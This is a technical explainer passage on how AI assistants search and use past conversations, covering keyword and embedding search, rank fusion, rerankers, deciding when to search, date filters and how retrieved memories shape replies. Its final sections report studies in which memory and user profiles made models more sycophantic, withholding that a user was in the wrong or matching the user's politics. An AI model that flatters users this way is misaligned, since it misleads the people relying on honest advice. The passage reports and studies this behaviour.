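If users share one index, it matters whether the system removes other people's passages before or after the search. With 100 million users there would be two trillion passages, and the ten closest to a question about hall paint would almost certainly all belong to other people, so removing them after the search would leave nothing. The public site that Huang and colleagues built filters after searching, and when too few results remain, it doubles k, the number of results it retrieves, and searches again. That is reasonable when the filter keeps one page in ten, but the search would have to retrieve far too many results if the filter kept only one passage in 100 million.

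Filtering first, then searching exactly among what remains, avoids this. In *VecDBLens*, which used 990,000 vectors, that approach stayed competitive on vectors of 128 numbers when the filter kept about 1,000 items or fewer. On vectors of 960 numbers, a graph index designed for filters handled more queries per second at every filter size. That would matter for a busy shop or news site, but for one person's 20,000 passages the difference is a few milliseconds.

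Filters can also cause a graph index to miss permitted items, because the search may need to pass through excluded items to reach them. *VecDBLens* tested the graph index ACORN on about 620,000 news articles with a filter for a three-day period. Building the graph more thoroughly, which should improve it, lowered index recall in half of the comparisons, in one case by 31 percentage points. A developer who adds a date filter to a graph index should compare its results with those of an exact search.

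Even a filter that works perfectly can exclude the evidence, because it removes passages from the results, whereas low similarity only moves them down the list. A search restricted to March finds W-104 but not W-140. That is enough to answer what the couple chose in March, but not to tell someone which paint to buy now. Project filters can separate the two remarks in the same way.

### Looking up the words

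Keyword search uses an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word, like the index of a book. To answer "Where did we use W-140?", the program looks up each word of the question and scores only the passages listed under those words.

BM25, the usual scoring formula, gives rare words more weight. A common version sets the weight of a word $t$ as

$$w(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

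where $N$ is the number of passages and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Suppose that among the user's 20,000 passages, 18,000 contain "the", 400 contain "paint" and two contain "W-140". The weights are then about 0.1, 3.9 and 9.0. BM25 increases a word's contribution if the passage repeats it, though by less each time, and reduces it if the passage is longer than average. The passage's score is the sum over all the words in the question.

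The two passages with "W-140" will therefore rank at or very near the top. A chat about W-104 gets no score for the code, because keyword search treats the two codes as different words. Embedding search places the codes close together, so it doesn't separate the chats as clearly.

Search results depend partly on how the program splits text into words. If it splits at hyphens, "W-140" becomes "w" and "140", so a mention of a sofa 140 cm wide is a partial match. If it keeps hyphens, a search for "W140" may not match "W-140".

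The November question, "What was that paint we picked for the hall?", contains no code. The user's message in the sofa chat was "No, we switched to the other one, W-140. Does it come in linen?" The two messages share only the words "we" and "the", so keyword search would do badly too. But once the first search has returned the March choice, the model could run a keyword search for "W-104", which appears in the sofa chat in the assistant's message just before the user's reply.

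BM25 is also fast. On 5.4 million documents in Lin's tests, it answered 470 questions per second, compared with 63 for HNSW and 7 for exact vector search, and it does not need to embed the question first. The embedding model ranked results better on 26 of the 29 collections, but BM25 did better on the other three, including the largest, the biomedical articles, where it scored 52.2 compared with 41.5.

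### Merging two rankings

Since the two methods fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the results. Lin notes that research consistently recommends such combinations. The program cannot just add the scores, because a cosine similarity never exceeds 1 and a BM25 score might be 15. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the positions:

$$\text{score}(p)=\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}(p)}$$

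Zhou and colleagues used the constant 60 in their tests. It keeps the top few places from counting for much more than the places just below them. As a result, a passage that both methods rank fairly high can beat one that only one method ranks first. For example, a passage that ranks 4th in both lists scores 1/64 + 1/64, or 0.031, while one that ranks 1st in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.016.

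Combining keyword and embedding rankings is usually sensible, but it can push an exact match too far down the results. Suppose the right passage for "Where did we use W-140?" ranks 1st by keywords and 300th by embedding. If each list adds 1/(60 + rank) to a passage's score, this one gets 0.016 + 0.003, or 0.019. Any passage in the first 44 of both lists scores higher, and these could include chats about W-104 that share a few ordinary words with the question. Ten such passages would push the right one out of the top ten. A developer can guard against this by giving keyword search more weight when the question contains a code, or by always keeping the first few results from each list.

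### Reading the question and the passage together

Retrieving more candidates also solves that problem if a reranker then sorts them. The reranker reads the question together with each passage, so it can connect "paint for the hall" with an exchange in which the assistant asks about the hall walls and the user answers "W-140", even in a chat about a sofa.

Reranking depends on the question, so the program cannot do it in advance. The user's passages average about 180 tokens, so reranking 100 of them means reading about 18,000 tokens for each question. Reranking all 20,000 passages would mean reading the entire history, which the search was supposed to avoid.

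Zhou and colleagues found that searching a chat history by embedding took about 0.01 seconds per question, including the time to embed the question. HyperMem, which uses a reranker with four billion weights, took 0.7 to 1.4 seconds to search topics, episodes and facts in turn. The reranker accounts for only part of that time. Writing the answer from raw search results took a little over a second on the same hardware, so at worst reranking about doubles the wait. Most people would probably accept that delay to get the right answer about an old chat.

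A typical reranker scores each passage separately. It may give the March choice and the May switch equally high scores, because each answers the question well on its own. A model needs both passages and their dates as input to determine that the second replaced the first.

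## Deciding when to search and what to search for

The assistant can find W-140 only if it runs a search with suitable words. Developers can make the program search before every reply, with the user's message as the query, or they can give the model a search tool and let it choose when to search. Searching every time misses fewer questions about the past, but most messages don't need it. A model with a tool can skip unnecessary searches and word the query better, but it may also fail to search when it should.

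### Search every time, or let the model choose

An automatic search takes very little time, but the model then has to read the results, relevant or not, which costs about a cent and a half for ten passages. With a search tool, the model has to write a query, wait for the results and read them before it can answer, so each search takes longer, but the model searches less often.

It is difficult to fairly compare assistants that consult their memory at fixed points with assistants that choose when to do so. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test that includes both settings, in which assistants carry out tasks for 20 fictional users. The requests are vaguer when the assistant chooses when to consult its memory, so a lower score there could come from the vagueness or from missed searches.

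Some designs first decide whether to search, using a step that takes less compute than the search itself. In *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a small, fast classifier classifies messages by whether they need memory, and those that make sense on their own go straight to the model. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) trains one component to make this decision at each turn and another to pick which memory to use.

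OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context only "when it is likely to improve a response", but doesn't say whether the chat model, a separate classifier or a fixed rule makes that judgement. If ChatGPT replies that it knows nothing about the user's hall paint, the user can't tell whether it searched and found nothing or never searched.

### The cues Claude was told to look for

More is known about Claude. Adversa AI's *Original Claude System Prompt*, which gives the current date as 6 February 2026, includes a long section on searching past chats. The text was extracted, so it may be inaccurate, but its two search tools have the same names as those Willison found in September 2025. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) reports finding both again in April 2026. Anthropic publishes Claude's general instructions but not its tool descriptions,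 so extraction is the main way to learn how Claude is supposed to use the tools.

According to the extracted text, Claude should search when a message assumes something that the current conversation doesn't contain. The signs include:

- past-tense verbs that imply an earlier exchange, such as "you suggested" or "we decided"
- possessives with no context, such as "my project"
- "the" before something not yet mentioned, as in "the bug"
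- pronouns that refer to nothing in the chat, as in "help me fix it"
- direct references, such as "as I mentioned before" or "do you remember"

"What was that paint we picked for the hall?" has several of these cues. "We picked" implies an earlier decision, and the user says "that paint" and "the hall" as if Claude already knows which ones they mean. A model following these instructions would almost certainly search. It should answer directly when asked "What's the capital of France?", which is one of the examples in the text.

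Claude then has to choose whether to search by topic, with conversation_search, or by date, with recent_chats. Each recent_chats call returns up to 20 chats, and Claude should stop after about five calls and tell the user that the list may be incomplete. If a message contains neither a usable topic nor a time, as in "What did we decide about that thing?", Claude should ask what the user means.

The instructions are also meant to prevent false denials. Claude should never say that it can't see previous conversations without first using one of the tools. In the version that Anthropic published for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Claude similarly has to check whether a suitable tool is available before concluding that it lacks access to past conversations.

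Cues like these depend on the user's wording, so they miss messages that don't mention past conversations but would benefit from them, such as the question about what to get from the hardware shop. *MemCog* (2026) argues that an assistant with memory only as a tool has nothing to prompt a search in these cases. On a test of unprompted recall, its system had a recall@5 of 59.5% when instructed to look for useful memories unasked and 44.9% when not. But such instructions lead to more searches, most of which will be for messages that need nothing from the past.

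### How often a message needs the past

Most memory tests can't show how often a search is worthwhile, because they consist of questions about the past. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. Ten users of an AI companion app agreed to the release of their chats, a total of 27,218 messages over periods of 36 to 120 days. A model reworded every message to remove names and other identifying details while keeping the meaning.

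The researchers took a random sample of 1,169 user messages and determined what information a good reply to each would need. They used a series of model calls to identify what each message referred to, search the history for it and check the evidence. People then audited the results. Only 40 messages, or 3.4%, needed anything from outside the current thread. Excluding cases where the thing referred to was still visible on the user's screen, the figure was 1.3%. The true rates may be somewhat higher because the checks could only remove links to the past.

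*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) reports a similar result from 40 people who used an AI diary for four months. It found explicit signs of memory use in 1.4% of user turns, including 66 cases in which the assistant brought up the past itself. Users asked about or referred back to an earlier conversation in only 73 of 10,795 messages, about 0.7%. The study counted only explicit wording, so this figure too is a minimum.

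At RealCompanion's rate, an assistant that searched before each of 100 replies would search unnecessarily 96 or 97 times. The extra text would cost a little under $1.50, with about five cents of that spent on messages that needed the past. That expense is tolerable for a paid product, but the irrelevant passages can also do harm, because models bring up the past more often when the program labels earlier messages as memories, even if nothing from the past is needed.

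### How far back the needed message is

When a reply did require earlier messages, the nearest was a median of 450 messages back and the furthest a median of 2,157. These figures include extra cases that Behnam and colleagues found by going through the rest of the conversations, because 40 cases would have been too few to study.

Retrieving only the last few messages scores well on average but rarely finds older messages. Across 1,477 messages whose replies drew on earlier text, the five most recent messages included a needed one 95.9% of the time. Most of those replies only had to continue the current thread. When the needed message was far back, the same method found it 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for picking messages at random.

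BM25 keyword search found a distant message in its top five results 24.8% of the time, eleven times as often as taking the latest messages did. It did better in the shorter histories, so its average over the ten people was higher, at 42.4%. The main comparison didn't include embedding search, which may well have found more.

A longer context window is more likely to contain the needed message, but only a very long one always does. The message was in the window 10.9% of the time with 8,000 tokens of context and 45.3% of the time with 128,000. A million tokens was enough to hold each of the ten histories in full.

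### Recognising the messages that need a search

The rarity of these messages matters because the model that Behnam and colleagues tested was only slightly better than guessing at picking them out. They gave it each message in the random sample, along with the three before it, and asked it whether the reply needed memory. They then measured how often it rated a message that needed memory above one that didn't. It scored between 0.53 and 0.60, depending on which messages the researchers compared, while guessing would score 0.50.

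At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 6 of the 40 messages that needed memory and wrongly flagged 40 others. Flagging 46 messages at random would have caught one or two, so the detector did better than chance, but an assistant that relied on it would have missed 34 of the messages that needed memory.

Questions that the researchers composed about each history were much easier to recognise than messages people had sent. A model that also saw three retrieved messages scored 0.80 on the composed questions and 0.55 on the real messages. The composed questions share more words with their evidence. The paint question is an easy case for deciding to search because it resembles them. "I'm finally doing the skirting boards this weekend" is harder because it doesn't ask for anything, though a helpful reply might mention the wall colour.

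This is evidence against small gates that receive only the latest few messages. It applies less to Claude or ChatGPT, whose models can use the whole current conversation and usually some saved facts about the user. A stronger model with more context might do considerably better.

The data is also limited, because two of the ten people supplied 73% of the messages and three had no messages in the study that depended on earlier ones. Only three people had histories longer than 2,157 messages, so at least half of the cases behind that median must come from them. Someone who has used the app for only a few weeks can't refer back that far.

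People probably refer back to past conversations more often with a work assistant than with a companion app. They tell a companion about their day, and a sympathetic reply often needs only the last message. Someone who uses an assistant to renovate a flat or write software keeps returning to the same decisions. RealCompanion and the diary study both found that messages that refer back are rare in casual conversation, but neither gives a rate for other uses.

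### Turning a message into a query

If the program searches automatically, the simplest query is the user's message itself, but a model with a search tool has to write its own query. The extracted instructions have Claude keep the words likely to appear in the old chat, such as topics, names and products, and drop words like "discuss", "yesterday" and "thing". For example, "What did we discuss about Chinese robots yesterday?" becomes "Chinese robots". For a question about a book by "the UK author", the suggested query adds "british", in case the old chat used that word.

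Under these rules, the November question would become something like "paint hall". The advice suits keyword search, and Adversa AI's text calls the tool "Topic/keyword-based search". This hints that Claude's search uses keywords but doesn't prove it, since an embedding model can also handle a two-word query.

Rewriting matters most when a message makes no sense alone. Suppose a user discussing hall paint types, "And what about the bedroom?" The message doesn't contain the word "paint", so searching with it alone could return chats about beds and curtains. A rewriter with access to the conversation can turn it into "bedroom wall paint colour". *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) trains a model to do this. The model receives the latest question followed by the earlier turns and rewrites only the question, using the earlier turns to work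 out what its words refer to.

Training of this kind usually rewards queries that find the right text. In *Learning User-Aware Recall*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight versions of each question and searched with each one. A version's reward depended mainly on whether the search returned the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and less on whether the final answer resembled the correct one. Training then made the versions with higher rewards more likely.

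In one example, someone had taken part in two charity events, and the question was about one of them, a tournament in May 2022. Without the training, the system answered only that the aim was to raise money for charity. With the trained rewriter's query, it found the right event, which had raised money for a dog shelter.

On eight LoCoMo conversations, training the rewriter slightly raised the average overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones, from 41.3 to 43.2 out of 100. Scores rose most on questions about time, from 47.8 to 52.5. These results compare the model with itself before training, so they don't show how much rewriting helps compared with searching for the user's own words.

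Sumida and colleagues compared searching with the user's own words to searching with rewritten queries, and rewriting made the search worse. They took 73 real messages in which diary users had referred to earlier conversations. Searching the full history with the user's own words found 78.7% of the relevant facts, while queries written by GPT-4.1 mini found 67.3%. The original words also did better in both smaller versions of the history.

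The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to describe an old conversation in the words they used at the time. For example, "The music Luke recommended the other day", where Luke is the diary's AI, already contains the words most likely to match. The rewriter often wrote several queries, but they shared a limit of ten results, so each could contribute only a few. It was also given only the message, without the rest of the current conversation, so it could reword a reference but couldn't work out what it referred to.

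These results are compatible. A rewriter should fill in what the message leaves out, but it has little to add to a message like the paint question, which already contains "paint" and "hall". To be safe, a program can run both the original and the rewritten query and merge the results, as long as those from the rewritten query don't displace the original's best matches.

### Turning "last spring" into dates

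Neither keyword search nor embedding search handles "last spring" well as plain text. A chat from March probably doesn't contain the word "spring", and an embedding of the phrase is likely to match chats about gardening or spring cleaning. The program needs a start date and an end date, which a model can work out if it knows today's date.

For a question asked in November 2026, "last spring" most likely means 1 March to 31 May 2026. That range includes both the choice of W-104 and the switch to W-140. In Australia, spring runs from September to November, so the model also needs the user's location. When the meaning is uncertain, a wide range is safer because a narrow one could exclude the evidence.

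The average gain of 11.3% that Wu and colleagues reported for date filters on stored exchanges hides uneven results. The table shows how often search found the evidence for questions about time in the longer version of LongMemEval:

| Text in the index | Passages returned | No date filter | Dates from GPT-4o | Dates from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 5 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 38.4% |
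| Exchanges | 10 | 49.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| Exchanges with extracted facts | 5 | 48.9% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| Exchanges with extracted facts | 10 | 55.0% | 72.2% | 57.0% |

With GPT-4o, the relative changes were gains of 7%, 8% and 31% and a loss of 1%, so most of the 11.3% average gain comes from a single comparison. When the program stored whole conversations, the average gain was smaller, at 6.8%, but results improved in all four comparisons. Date filters seem worth having, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

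The date ranges from Llama, a much smaller model, worsened three of the four results for exchanges. The researchers had told both models not to guess a range if the question didn't refer to a time. Asked on 10 March whether the user had started the tomato seeds or the marigolds first, Llama still limited the search to 1–10 March. GPT-4o correctly gave no range. Today's small models may make this mistake less often, but a developer should test for it.

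The results also depend on which date the filter uses. Wu and colleagues stored the dates of events mentioned in the text, so a chat in June about painting the hall in April would count as April. The recent_chats tool in Claude's extracted instructions filters by when a chat was last updated. If the user reopened a March chat about paint in July to ask about brushes, a search for chats from the spring might leave it out.

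Those instructions give date filters for recent_chats but none for conversation_search, so Claude has to choose between the two tools when a question has both a topic and a period, such as "the hall paint from last spring". If the period is specific, Claude should fetch the chats from those dates and look through them. A user who has one chat a day would have 92 from the spring. Fetching them takes five calls of 20, which is about the suggested limit, so a heavier user's chats wouldn't all fit.

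### Searching again after a poor result

A model with a search tool can try again if the first attempt fails. Claude's extracted instructions suggest broader terms when a search returns little and different settings when the results are irrelevant. Research systems make the decision to search again more explicit. In *All-in-One Memory* (2026), the model adds any useful evidence from each search to its notes, with the original dialogue, then decides whether to search for what is still missing or answer from the notes. *EMIR²* (2026) also checks what is missing from the evidence so far, and stops when it has enough or reaches a fixed limit.

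One search is often enough. *AMA-Bench* (2026) describes a system that searches by embedding, then checks whether the results are enough to answer the question. In a sample of 200 questions, it usually judged that they were. It ran a follow-up keyword search for 23.5% of the questions, typically to count things across a long record, and a search through linked items for 10%. The questions were about records of AI agents at work, so these shares may differ for personal chats.

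A second search can improve answers, as it did for all three models that He and colleagues tested on LongMemEval-S. But Wang and Dong (2026), in *MGRetrieval*, object that many systems repeat the same kind of search over the same store, which takes time and may find little new. Their method first searches a small part of the store that fits the question's intent, then gradually widens the search until it has enough information.

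The paint question shows why the second query has to contain something new:

1. The model searches for "paint hall". The top ten passages include the March choice of W-104 and nine others about decorating. The sofa chat isn't among them.
2. If the model answers now, it says "W-104", with a link to a real conversation.
3. If it searches for "hallway wall colour" instead, it will probably get much the same passages, because the new query means the same as the old one.
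4. If it searches for the exact code "W-104", keyword search returns the few passages that contain it. One is from the sofa chat in May, where the assistant asked whether the hall walls were still W-104.
5. The program returns that message with the one after it, in which the user says, "No, we switched to the other one, W-140." The model can now give the right answer and mention the change.

The second search worked only because the first supplied the code, and the first would not have been enough alone. The last step also depends on the program returning the neighbouring message, or on the model opening the chat to read on. If the model had only the assistant's question about the walls, it would not know what the user replied.

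The difficulty is getting the model to make the second search. Claude is instructed to search again when the results are poor, and the research systems stop when the evidence looks sufficient. Here the first result looks good because it is about the right room, contains a paint code and answers the question as worded. A better rule would be to check for later mentions whenever the answer is something that people change, such as a paint colour, an address or a deadline. This adds one more search for some questions, but that is a much smaller inconvenience than buying the wrong paint.

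## How the model uses, ignores or overuses what was found

Once the search has returned the remark about W-140, the program places it in the context window and the model writes its reply. The model can still answer "W-104", or give general advice on choosing a hall colour. It can also make the opposite mistake and mention the hall paint in a reply about something else. Developers can reduce either fault, but many of the methods make the other worse.

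### What the model receives

A passage from the sofa chat might reach the model in a form like this:

| Part | Text in the paint example |
|---|---|
| Heading | Earlier messages from this user's chats |
| Source | "Sofa for the hallway", with a link |
| Date | 14 May 2026 |
| Passage | The assistant's question about whether the hall walls are still W-104, and the user's reply: "No, we switched to the other one, W-140. Does it come in linen?" |
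| New message | "What was that paint we picked for the hall?" |

Besides the date, the passage includes the speakers' names, which show that W-140 came from the user, not the assistant. Behnam and colleagues used a similar layout in their tests on the companion-app chats, with a heading, each earlier message and its sender, and then the new message. They cut every earlier message to 220 characters, which saves space but could remove a code near the end of a long message.

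The model processes the passage like any other text in the context window. It calculates how likely each possible next token is from everything in that window, and the passage makes "W-140" more likely. The model may still not use the passage, and no later step compares the reply with it unless the developer adds a check.

### Wrong answers from the right passages

He et al. and Zhou et al. gave models the evidence directly, without a search, and 7% to 27% of the answers were still wrong, depending on the model and the test. Some of these errors came from faulty reasoning, and some were probably grading mistakes, so the models ignored the evidence less often than that.

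Neglect is harder to measure in real conversations, because a good reply may not need to mention the past. Behnam and colleagues took 404 messages that referred to something outside the current thread and gave a model the earlier messages they had linked to each. The model used the past in 69.8% of its replies. Not all of the rest were failures, since only 167 of the 404 reference replies used the past. For those 167 cases, supplying the linked messages instead of the latest three raised the average reply score by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 2.

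### Position in a long prompt

A model may ignore a passage because of where it is in the prompt. *TimeStampEval* (2025) recounts early evidence from 2023. Liu and colleagues found that models did best when the relevant text was at the beginning or end of the prompt and much worse when it was in the middle, which became known as the "lost in the middle" effect. Claude 2.1 found only 27% of the facts testers had hidden in long documents. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4.1 found all such facts in prompts of up to a million tokens.

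Researchers disagree about the cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) attributes the effect to the models' architecture, which favours both ends of the text even before training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reproduced it by training models on a mix of tasks, some needing early information and others recent information. The effect has largely disappeared in the newest models.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave a range of models 20 documents with each question and moved the one containing the answer through five positions. Averaged over four languages, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8.0 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Some of GPT-5.2's gap is probably chance, since 2.2 points is 11 of the 500 questions per language. The researchers describe models that reason at length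 before answering as almost unaffected by the answer's position.

Position should matter even less for the paint question, because ten passages total under 2,000 tokens. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) also cites a 2025 finding that position has little effect in ordinary retrieval, where a bad position weakens misleading passages as much as useful ones.

The position of the question itself can still greatly affect accuracy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a maths problem either at the end of a long prompt or in the middle, surrounded by other unanswered maths problems. In a test of 50 problems at 8,000 tokens, moving the problem from the end to the middle reduced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy from 100% to 68% and MiMo-V2.5-Pro's from 100% to 44%. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end raised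 their accuracy to 96% and 100%, respectively.

The prompt was deliberately confusing. In the older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. A chat history rarely contains dozens of competing questions. But when a model uses a search tool, the results come after the user's question, and several long results can leave it far from the end. Repeating the question after the results adds a few tokens and might help, although the experiment did not test this.

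### What the other passages do

The top ten results will usually include passages that do not answer the question. Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Makes the Difference*, studied how such passages change the reply. They divided retrieved memories into five types, which might look like this for the paint question:

- An answer memory contains the answer, as the sofa chat does.
- A clarifying memory identifies what the question refers to, such as a chat that explains which of two halls the user is painting.
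- An enriching memory adds something useful, such as the choice of a matt finish.
- A distracting memory looks relevant but misleads, such as the colour of the bedroom.
- An irrelevant memory concerns something else, such as a tax return.

The researchers gave GPT-4o only the answer memories from the top 15 results, then added the memories of one other type. The table counts only the questions whose score changed and shows the percentage that improved. At 50%, as many questions improved as got worse. The first figure in each cell is for LongMemEval-M, the benchmark's longer version, and the second for Long-MT-Bench+.

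| Added to the answer memories | Correct answer | Respects what the user said earlier | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying memories | 60% / 100% | 75% / 100% | 89% / 100% |
| Enriching memories | 53% / 65% | 50% / 71% | 63% / 68% |
| Distracting memories | 42% / 50% | 39% / 33% | 49% / 75% |
| Irrelevant memories | 46% / 53% | 38% / 36% | 52% / 53% |

Clarifying memories helped most, but so few questions had any that the exact percentages are unreliable. Distracting and irrelevant memories had no consistent effect on whether the answer was correct. They did more harm to how well the model followed conditions the user had set earlier, such as a budget or a dislike. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well be harder to distract.

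Accuracy also depends on the number of passages. When Wang and colleagues tried up to 100, accuracy generally rose as they added passages and then fell, and the number of passages reflected in the reply peaked between 5 and 50. Returning ten is therefore reasonable, although questions that require counting may need more.

Search results can also make replies worse when they replace part of the current conversation. When Behnam and colleagues gave the model ten messages found by keyword search, its replies scored 1.43 out of 2, the same as with no earlier messages. Its replies scored 1.63 when it was given the ten latest messages instead. Most of the users' messages continued the current thread, which the keyword search often left out. A program should therefore add search results to the current conversation rather than replace part of it.

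### Conflicts with training and with the current request

The model learned nothing in training about this user's hall, so W-140 can't contradict its trained knowledge, but a claim about the wider world can. Suppose the user once wrote that this type of paint needs no drying time between coats, and now asks when to apply the second coat. A good reply would use the saved details about the user's paint and correct the claim about drying.

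There is some evidence that memory makes models worse at resisting false claims. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes questions that contain a false claim related to the user's interests. GPT-4o mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting these claims without memory, but 39 when the program supplied passages from past conversations. The false claim was in the question, though, so the test doesn't measure how often a model believes a false statement in an old chat.

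Wang and colleagues also found that supplying retrieved history tended to make GPT-4o less accurate about general facts. Where the accuracy score changed, it fell in 71% of cases on one dataset and 82% on the other. They attribute this to longer, more specific replies, which contain more claims that can be wrong. This is a different problem from a conflict between two sources, and neither experiment shows which source a model follows when they disagree.

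A retrieved passage can also conflict with the current conversation. If the user has just mentioned repainting the hall green, the model should treat W-140 as out of date. The best-measured case is a stored preference that does not suit the current task.

### Preferences that the question does not mention

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes three levels of relevance for a remembered fact, based on whether the user would think of it themselves. When a user orders food, a liking for Sichuan food might be relevant, while being vegetarian always is, and the user shouldn't have to repeat it. Neither fact is relevant to a question about the weather.

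In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which of a user's preferences suit a particular message. They created ten users, each with five preferences about style, and asked models to write formal messages for them, such as a loan application or a letter to a tax officer. Three annotators decided which preferences suited each message. For example, a preference for bold text might suit a tax letter, but one for jokes would not.

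All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so any neglect came from how they used the preferences. They applied suitable preferences in 50% to 89% of cases and unsuitable ones in 38% to 86%. In one example, a model signed a message to an insurance agent with the nickname "Rambo".

The prompt may have encouraged this. It copied a heading that ChatGPT used in September 2025, under which the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". The researchers then added an instruction to include only the preferences that suited the task:

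| Model | Suitable preferences applied: before → after | Unsuitable preferences applied: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% → 84.9% | 86.5% → 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% → 84.8% | 61.2% → 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% → 84.8% | 53.0% → 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% → 86.6% | 41.0% → 21.5% |

The instruction increased neglect by 1 to 4 points but reduced misuse by much more, so developers of an assistant that writes emails clearly should include something like it.

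The trade-off would probably be worse in ordinary chat, because the researchers kept only the cases on which all three annotators agreed, and a formal letter gives strong hints about what belongs in it. An assistant that mentions personal details only when they are clearly called for might leave out the tin of W-140 when the user asks what to get from the hardware shop.

Longer reasoning alone did not solve the problem. Yoon and colleagues compared two model families with and without reasoning, and in both, reasoning raised the use of suitable and unsuitable preferences alike. In one failed case, the model ticked off each preference in its written reasoning, including the sarcastic tone. But with the added instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 used more of the suitable preferences and fewer of the unsuitable ones than the version without reasoning.

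### The word "memories"

Behnam and colleagues found that the heading above the retrieved text affects how often the model uses it. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the same ten messages from a keyword search under two headings, "Retrieved memories" and "Earlier messages from this chat". Another model checked whether each reply mentioned a specific detail about the past that was not in the user's message.

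| User's message | "Earlier messages" | "Retrieved memories" |
|---|---|---|
| Needed nothing from before (120 messages) | 50.8% | 60.8% |
| Opened a new session (434 messages) | 48.6% | 59.9% |
| Pointed outside the current thread (404 messages) | 48.5% | 62.6% |

Use of past messages rose by 10 to 14 points in every group, including the two in which none were needed, plausibly because the word "memories" suggests that someone has already judged the text worth using. The order of the messages changed along with the heading, from best match first to oldest first, so the heading may not account for the whole increase. The researchers tested only one model.

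The rates in both columns are high. Even under the plainer heading, about half of the replies mentioned the past for no good reason. No replies did so when the prompt contained no earlier messages, so in this test the model was using those messages merely because they were there, not inventing a shared history.

### Personal details in unrelated replies

Hu and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this kind of overuse, with 1,700 questions for 20 users based on the LoCoMo conversations. Some questions have nothing to do with the user. For example, someone who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP and HTTPS, two web protocols, differ. Others test whether the model will agree with something false or take the user's side, and still others whether it gives much the same reply to different questions. A higher score means less overuse. The last column shows how well each system answered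 LoCoMo's ordinary memory questions. All figures are for GPT-4o mini.

| Memory system | Overall score | Score on unrelated questions | LoCoMo questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 99.9 | Not tested |
| Plain search | 56.0 | 77.6 | 48.7% |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 48.2 | 6.1% |
| MemU | 40.5 | 38.0 | 56.8% |
| MemOS | 41.9 | 42.7 | 77.9% |

Across all the models tested, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. A model without memory scores almost perfectly on unrelated questions because it has no personal details to misuse, so comparing memory systems with each other is more useful. MemOS answered many more memory questions correctly than plain search did, but it also led to much more overuse. Mem0 did badly on both, and its 6.1% score is so low that there was probably a problem with the setup.

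The search caused part of the problem by returning memories even for questions that had nothing to do with the user. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention per token as the question. Attention is the set of weights a model uses to combine information from earlier tokens, and it is only a rough guide to what shaped the reply.

A better search would not be enough, because some memories resemble the question but don't belong in the reply. If the invented user asks how hall paint differs from bathroom paint, the search will easily find the user's colour, W-140. But the question is about moisture and washable finishes, so a reply built around the colour would not answer it.

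Users don't necessarily want more personal replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study, 87 people judged answers to their own questions, and some of the answers drew on their own memories. They did not consistently prefer the answers that used memory, and they liked heavier personalisation less.

### Agreeing with the user

A profile can also make a model more likely to side with the user. *PersistBench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy, where stored beliefs or traits influence a reply that should be neutral and factual.

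Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to test whether context makes models more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

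The models gave this advice without any history, with a profile extracted from a student's chats, or with the chats themselves. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with a profile | Change with the full chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
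| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. That would fit the results for the "memories" and ChatGPT headings, where the wording around the stored text also encouraged the model to use it.

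Some of the effect has nothing to do with the user, since long, unrelated conversations raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, shows that a profile need not have this effect, but one model is not enough to show that the problem has gone away in newer ones.

Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having the chats in the prompt made no overall difference to the match. But it was 0.25 to 0.5 points closer, on a four-point scale, when the model could work out the student's politics from the chats than when it couldn't.

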